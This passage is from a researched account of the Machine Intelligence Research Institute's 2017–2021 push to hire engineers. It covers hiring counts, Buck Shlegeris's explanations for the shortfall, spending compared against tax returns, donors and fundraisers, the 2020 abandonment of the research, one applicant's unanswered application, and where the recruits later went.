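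The eight people MIRI named publicly are not the same eight it counted, because Shlegeris was apparently outside the count and Nix had not started. That leaves six names. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported five new research staff besides Nix, but the fundraising post named only three of them, and the other two remained anonymous.

MIRI's phrase "up eight" seems to count hires, since the three hires of 2018 and the five in the newsletter add up to exactly eight, though it could also mean growth after subtracting departures. Even so, few people can have left without being replaced. MIRI (2017) had said that its planned expansion would roughly double the research staff, which implies that it started with about ten. Adding nine gives 19, close to the 20 that MIRI reported.

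MIRI hired no faster during the push than before it. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) names five research staff who joined in 2017: Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. Eight joined in the two years of the push. In 2017, however, departures had offset much of the hiring. The team's growth in 2018 and 2019 seems to owe at least as much to people staying as to the new recruiting.

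MIRI had set the goal partly to get more people working on the new research. Kmett and Hubinger were not working on it full-time, so at most six of the eight who joined were, and MIRI did not say how many. It still expected to keep growing at about the same rate, and forecast around ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

### Why MIRI hired fewer engineers than Shlegeris expected

Shlegeris forecast that MIRI would hire about ten engineers in the year from November 2018, which would have taken it past its two-year goal for all research staff. A year later, someone asked him why MIRI had publicly announced only two, Kmett and Payor. He replied that MIRI had hired around five, some of whom it had not yet announced, and that he had been "off by a factor of two".

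Even a count of five may make the forecast look better than it was. MIRI announced Kmett and Payor within weeks of it, and Soares had first approached Kmett at least six months earlier, so Shlegeris may well have had one or both in mind. Still, five engineers in that year, plus Weinstein-Raun before it, would make about six of MIRI's eight hires, so MIRI did get mostly engineers, as it had wanted.

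Speaking for himself and not for MIRI, Shlegeris gave several reasons for the shortfall, mainly that he had come to think MIRI needed to be pickier about technical ability. He thought that in MIRI's kind of work, relatively small differences in competence led to relatively large differences in output. The problems were abstract, and MIRI used what he called "a lot of crazy abstractions", including various Haskell techniques. These made programmers who understood them more productive and their code more reliable, but hindered people who found them hard to learn.

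MIRI's lack of management raised its hiring standard further, because engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on and how. To decide well, they needed to understand everything the group was doing and where their own work fitted. Shlegeris thought it plausible that with more management capacity MIRI could have hired engineers who were great in many ways but lacked some of the strengths it required. For the same reason, he had become choosier about "culture fit", by which he meant confidence that someone would do well in a fairly self-directed place.

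His last reason was the delay that internships and trials added, which made hires lag behind the number of candidates he was excited about.

If the cause was delay, the problem should correct itself, and the five hires MIRI made after May 2019 suggest that it partly did. MIRI could also try to fix a shortage of management. A higher technical bar was more serious, because the original plan relied on engineers from many backgrounds being able to contribute. Shlegeris was now describing work that engineers had to understand as a whole before they could be of much use, and MIRI would not explain most of it to outsiders.

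His reasons also help explain why posts like MIRI's stayed open, which had puzzled Jeff Kaufman. Most of Kaufman's guesses were about why engineers did not apply, whereas Shlegeris was mainly explaining why MIRI did not hire more of the people it met. Both explanations could be true. MIRI could overcome the obstacles of pay and location when it wanted someone badly enough, as it did with Kmett, but it also turned away Milchior, a good programmer who was willing to come. MIRI did not publish how many engineers applied or at what stage it rejected them, so outsiders cannot tell which problem prevented more hires.

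Shlegeris believed that many people who would suit MIRI did not realise it. Before listing the reasons for the shortfall, he asked readers not to let those reasons deter them from applying, and wrote that "there is great honor in applying to jobs from which you get rejected". He also offered to tell anyone who emailed him whether they might plausibly fit.

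## What the growth cost and how it ended, 2017–2021

In December 2017, MIRI forecast spending $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019 if it hired around ten people. It hired eight, and in 2019 it spent about $6 million.

American nonprofits must file a public tax return each year. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects MIRI's returns, so outsiders can check the figures MIRI gave its donors.

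| Year | Forecast, and when MIRI made it | Spending, by MIRI's account | Expenses in the tax return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8M (December 2017) | Just over $3.75M | $3.66M |
| 2019 | $3.5M (December 2017), $4.8M (November 2018) | About $6M | $6.05M |
| 2020 | $6.8M (December 2019) | Slightly above $7.4M | $7.72M |

The two sets of figures agree fairly well. The 2018 return is a little lower than MIRI's own total, probably because accountants spread the cost of an office renovation over several years. The 2020 return is about $300,000 higher than MIRI's estimate, which MIRI made before the year was over.

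MIRI's spending exceeded its first forecasts by about a third in 2018 and about 70 per cent in 2019. Its later forecasts were better. In 2020 it overspent by only about 9 per cent, mostly because it had to relocate staff and take precautions during the pandemic.

MIRI told donors that salaries made up "the vast majority" of its expenses. In its tax returns, pay was about 53 per cent of expenses in each year from 2018 to 2020, not counting benefits and payroll taxes. Total pay rose from about $1.2 million in 2017 to $4.1 million in 2020. This accounted for just over half of the growth in spending, and MIRI's other costs grew about as fast.

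MIRI also paid some of the new staff much more than the old. The highest salary in the 2017 return is Yudkowsky's $125,000. In 2019 Kmett earned $428,513, more than three times as much as Soares, who ran the institute, and about 13 per cent of everything MIRI paid its staff. Most engineers earned far less. A former employee who had helped with recruiting later guessed that they got between $100,000 and $200,000, or perhaps 60 per cent of what Facebook would have paid them.

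### The overspend of 2018

In 2018 MIRI spent about $950,000 more than it had forecast. By MIRI's account, about $300,000 of this went on a new office in Berkeley. Few suitable offices were on the market, and the best one had to be leased from 1 November, two months before MIRI could move in. MIRI paid to secure it, then paid for renovations because the open layout did not suit its researchers.

The nine research interns accounted for about $170,000, or roughly $19,000 each, and the two retraining grants for $54,000. That leaves a little over $400,000. Much of it went to the AIRCS workshops, and the rest went to visa lawyers, raises for staff whom MIRI had been paying well below market rates, and smaller items. MIRI did not publish a separate figure for the workshops, but even if all of the remaining money had gone to them, the extra cost would have been about $53,000 for each of the eight.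 That is low for technical recruiting, although it excludes the time of the researchers who taught there.

MIRI had more money than it expected, and it decided to spend some of it on recruiting more widely and on a quieter office. It did not regard this as a loss of control. The office was a one-off cost, but the larger payroll needed continued funding.

### Who paid

The extra money came largely from cryptocurrency. Prices were very high during MIRI's yearly fundraiser in December 2017, and cryptocurrency made up 42 per cent of what MIRI received that year. The fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, twice its highest target. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum among its largest donors for 2017, and a different anonymous Ethereum investor for 2018 and 2021. The second investor's 2018 gift of $1.02 million was then the largest single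 donation MIRI had received from an individual.

MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018 from 637 contributors. Open Philanthropy gave $1.4 million, including the money for retraining grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools and distributes donations from effective altruists, recommended two grants totaling $529,000. Another $951,817 came from 348 donors during the December fundraiser, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019).

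Matching money made up about 37 per cent of the fundraiser's total. Facebook offered $7 million to match donations to charities, starting at five in the morning, New York time, one day in late November, and the money ran out within 16 seconds. By then 11 of MIRI's supporters had made 20 donations worth $40,072. A group of professional poker players and their backers matched another $229,000 over the following month.

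Small donors mattered less as the budget grew. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) announced a grant of $2,652,500 over two years. By December 2020, Open Philanthropy had given $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million that MIRI (2020) reported receiving that year. Its share of MIRI's income rose from a little over a quarter in 2018 to more than two thirds in 2020. Another $903,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker that also supports AI safety work.

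### Fundraising targets and reserves

MIRI set its fundraising targets by working out how long its money would last. In 2017 it decided to increase its reserve from one year of spending to a year and a half, because it was now larger. It then calculated how fast it could grow without falling below that level. If it raised $625,000, it could carry out its plans for 2018, and $850,000 would cover both years. With $1.25 million, it could hire about twice as fast or pay new staff more.

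The next year MIRI used a simpler rule of raising enough each year to pay for the next. It expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, or up to $5.5 million if it grew quickly, and had already raised about $4.3 million by late November. It therefore set targets of $500,000 and $1.2 million. The fundraiser comfortably passed the first but missed the second.

The 2019 fundraiser did worse, raising $601,120 against a target of $1 million, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*. MIRI offered eight possible reasons and said it did not know how much each one mattered. Ethereum was worth far less than in 2017, and some donors were waiting for the price to recover. MIRI had joined one matching scheme instead of three. Nobody had given more than $100,000, which could simply be bad luck in a fundraiser that depends on a few large gifts. Some supporters who had been earning money to donate had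 moved into direct work, a change MIRI's recruiters had been encouraging.

The list also included MIRI's policy of keeping research private. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or could not judge the institute without seeing more of its work.

The failed fundraiser did little to slow the hiring. MIRI fell about $400,000 short, or about three weeks of spending at the rate it planned for 2020. It began that year with enough in reserve for 1.2 to 1.4 years. The tax return supports this, since it shows net assets of $8.6 million, enough for about 15 months of spending at the 2020 budget.

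### How outsiders judged research they could not see

Every December, a reviewer writing under the name Larks compared AI safety organisations' output with their budgets to help donors choose between them. Before the secrecy policy, Larks called MIRI's work a "long-shot bet" on its view of the future, but thought MIRI was "basically irreplaceable" if that view was right.

This method stopped working when MIRI stopped publishing most of its results. In December 2018 the reviewer accepted that some research might have to be secret, and did not want a charity to publish dangerous ideas just to please its donors. But an organisation might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, because its staff enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong, and outsiders could not tell which reason applied. A few large donors could read the secret work and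 vouch for it to everyone else, but the reviewer had not heard of any such arrangement at MIRI.

A year later the reviewer's opinion had hardly changed. The reviewer thought MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent and so probably believed their work was important, but that talented people had spent years in isolation on useless projects before. The reviewer praised the AIRCS workshops as a way into the field. MIRI's own admission that progress had been slow got little weight, because the reviewer thought organisations differ so much in how they talk about themselves that such an admission may only reflect the author's modesty.

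That rule was reasonable for comparing charities, but here it led the reviewer to discount the best evidence available. Only MIRI's staff could see the research, and they were already reporting disappointment.

### Slow progress and a plan to keep growing

In its review of 2018, MIRI called its progress on the new research "steady and significant" but significantly slower than it would have liked. It attributed the slow pace partly to the usual difficulties of developing software.

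In December 2019 Soares wrote that progress that year had been slower than expected too. He felt a little less confused each week, and gave the example of noticing that order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed by how much time he had spent sorting out his own ideas. He had expected exciting results sooner, but still thought they would come before too long.

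MIRI decided to keep hiring. It planned to add around ten more research staff by the end of 2021 and to hold ten AIRCS workshops in 2020, up from eight in 2019. The plan, like the whole expansion, assumed that more hours of work would produce faster progress, but more engineers would not help if the problem lay in the ideas. After two years, MIRI had no major result from the new research to support its assumption.

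### The hiring halt of 2020

The pandemic stopped the plan within a few months. In March 2020 MIRI moved much of its work out of Berkeley to more rural places, and some staff worked remotely. It had relied on workshops and internships to get to know candidates in person, and it could no longer run them as before.

One person who applied just before this described the experience in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*, posted in June 2022. The applicant applied for a software engineering job in late February 2020 and took the online programming quiz. On 9 March the company that ran the quiz wrote that the applicant had done particularly well. Shlegeris turned them down the same day, but sent a list of tasks they could complete to be reconsidered, each of which looked like about a week's work. The applicant chose a set of exercises in Lean, a language for proofs that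 a computer can check, and sent in the solutions. Shlegeris wrote that he would get back to them about the next step.

Two months later he told them that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he had put them on a list of people to contact when it resumed. The software job stayed on MIRI's website.

### "Largely failed"

By the end of 2020 MIRI had lost confidence in the research itself. In MIRI's strategy update that December, Soares wrote that he had been most excited about an attempt to find new, practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. He said this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

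Soares did not know why the research had failed. He thought MIRI might have carried it out poorly, the subject might have been too difficult, or the underlying theory might have been flawed. The cause matters for judging the hiring, because stronger engineers or better management might have corrected poor execution but could not have fixed a wrong theory. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory, which suggests that they took poor execution seriously as an explanation.

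He also considered whether the project was moving fast enough to matter before AGI arrived. MIRI's leaders thought AGI might not be far off, and that it was better to give up on work that was too slow and look for something else. They had no replacement ready, and they were just as pessimistic about most other alignment research.

The pandemic may have brought the decision forward. Many of MIRI's researchers had spent the year living and working together in small groups in the countryside, and they felt they were testing important questions sooner and changing course more often. MIRI described the move away from the 2017 research as the biggest of these changes. It was also considering leaving Berkeley permanently, two years after telling recruits they would have to live there to join its most exciting projects.

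Some of the staff who had worked on the failed research left MIRI because it no longer needed what they were best at. Others tried to rescue parts of the research or moved on to new experiments. MIRI did not say how many people were in each group. Its wage bill fell by only about 3 per cent in 2021, partly because Kmett's pay rose by $200,000 that year.

MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it had enough money and no settled plan to present to donors. It then became richer than ever and could afford to hire on a large scale, but it had just given up the work that required such hiring. A long-time supporter promised $2.5 million a year for four years and about $5.6 million more in 2025, which MIRI called by far its largest donation. Its 2021 tax return shows revenue of $25.6 million, more than four times the 2017 figure.

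The AIRCS workshops also ended. In October 2021, Salamon, the CFAR co-founder and a MIRI board member, said MIRI had paid for them in order to recruit for particular research programmes, which it had since discontinued. She said this was the main reason the workshops had not resumed once vaccines were available.

### The applicant's wait and the argument of 2022

Nobody had told the applicant any of this directly. In February 2021, after almost a year, they asked publicly whether MIRI was still hiring. Salamon replied that it was hiring less because of the pandemic, and also because some of its research programmes were regrouping and working out which directions made sense. She knew of three recent hires, all for unusual roles. She admitted that MIRI should have updated its job advertisements and had been putting it off. By then Shlegeris had mostly left MIRI, though he still did some contract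 work on applications.

The applicant heard nothing more about the job, and by June 2022 no longer believed that the pandemic was the reason. They thought MIRI had already stopped needing programmers by the end of February 2020 and had used the pandemic as an excuse. They were probably wrong about the date, because only two months earlier MIRI had been planning ten more hires and ten more workshops. But by December 2020 at the latest, MIRI did have little need for the engineers it had been advertising for.

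The replies to *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* suggest disorganisation more than deceit. A former employee wrote that MIRI tracked applications in a task-management program, but nobody checked whether applicants were being overlooked, and there were no targets for how quickly to answer. Clear cases got a reply, but people who were hard to place often waited a long time or never heard back because whoever read their application could not decide whether to reject them. The former employee thought MIRI should have told these people that they were on a waiting list and had about a 90 per cent chance of being rejected. Another commenter said that large technology companies treat applicants no better. The applicant replied that a plain rejection would have been kinder, since a rejected candidate can apply again six months later, while someone told to wait feels unable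 to.

In 2022, a wider argument began online about why an institute with so much money hired so few people. Some critics thought MIRI should offer millions of dollars to Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, or pay a recruitment firm to find talent. Others objected to its careers page, which advised future research fellows to attend a workshop, go to local meetups and publish ideas on a forum before they applied. One critic wrote that the page read like instructions for joining a cult. People with good offers elsewhere saw the advice as months of unpaid work for a small chance of a job at a single employer.

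MIRI's defenders answered that it was short of people who could judge alignment research, not money. Telling whether such research is any good takes experience and close reading, so each new researcher uses up the time of the few people who can do it. Someone who comes mainly for the salary may also produce work that looks impressive but is useless. These are serious objections to hiring many theorists, but they apply less to engineers, whom MIRI first recruited to help implement experiments it already wanted to run.

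A former employee who had shared responsibility for recruiting gave a more specific explanation. MIRI was short of managers, as Shlegeris had said in 2019, and had nobody whose main talent was recruiting. Shlegeris was its best recruiter, but he was also good at research, so he never recruited full-time, and MIRI may have lost candidates by replying slowly. The money had also arrived after MIRI had grown used to paying people only what they needed. The former employee estimated that recruiting took about one year of Shlegeris's time and that the people MIRI hired did roughly the equivalent of one year of his work. This is a rough guess from memory, but it is the only such estimate from someone who took part in the recruiting.

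### Where the recruits went

Kmett stayed the longest of the engineers whose later careers are public. He earned $599,902 at MIRI in 2021 and later ran software engineering at Groq, which designs AI chips. Hubinger, whose research had never depended on the engineering project, was still among MIRI's best-paid employees in 2022, two years after the project had failed. He later joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Shlegeris helped found Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. MIRI helped set up an office space that Redwood shared with other groups, and began suggesting Redwood to researchers and engineers who did not fit MIRI's narrower needs.

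The tax returns contain less about the others because they list only officers and the best-paid employees. Schlatter earned $179,933 in 2020 but is not on the 2021 list, which includes people with lower salaries than that, so he had probably left or cut his hours by then.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a new direction. In 2023 it made policy and communications its main work, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It continued some research, but thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that its December 2025 fundraiser, the first since the disappointing one of 2019, raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted. Early in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune had also paid for most of Open Philanthropy's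 grants, gave MIRI another $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI said it could now be much more confident about hiring.
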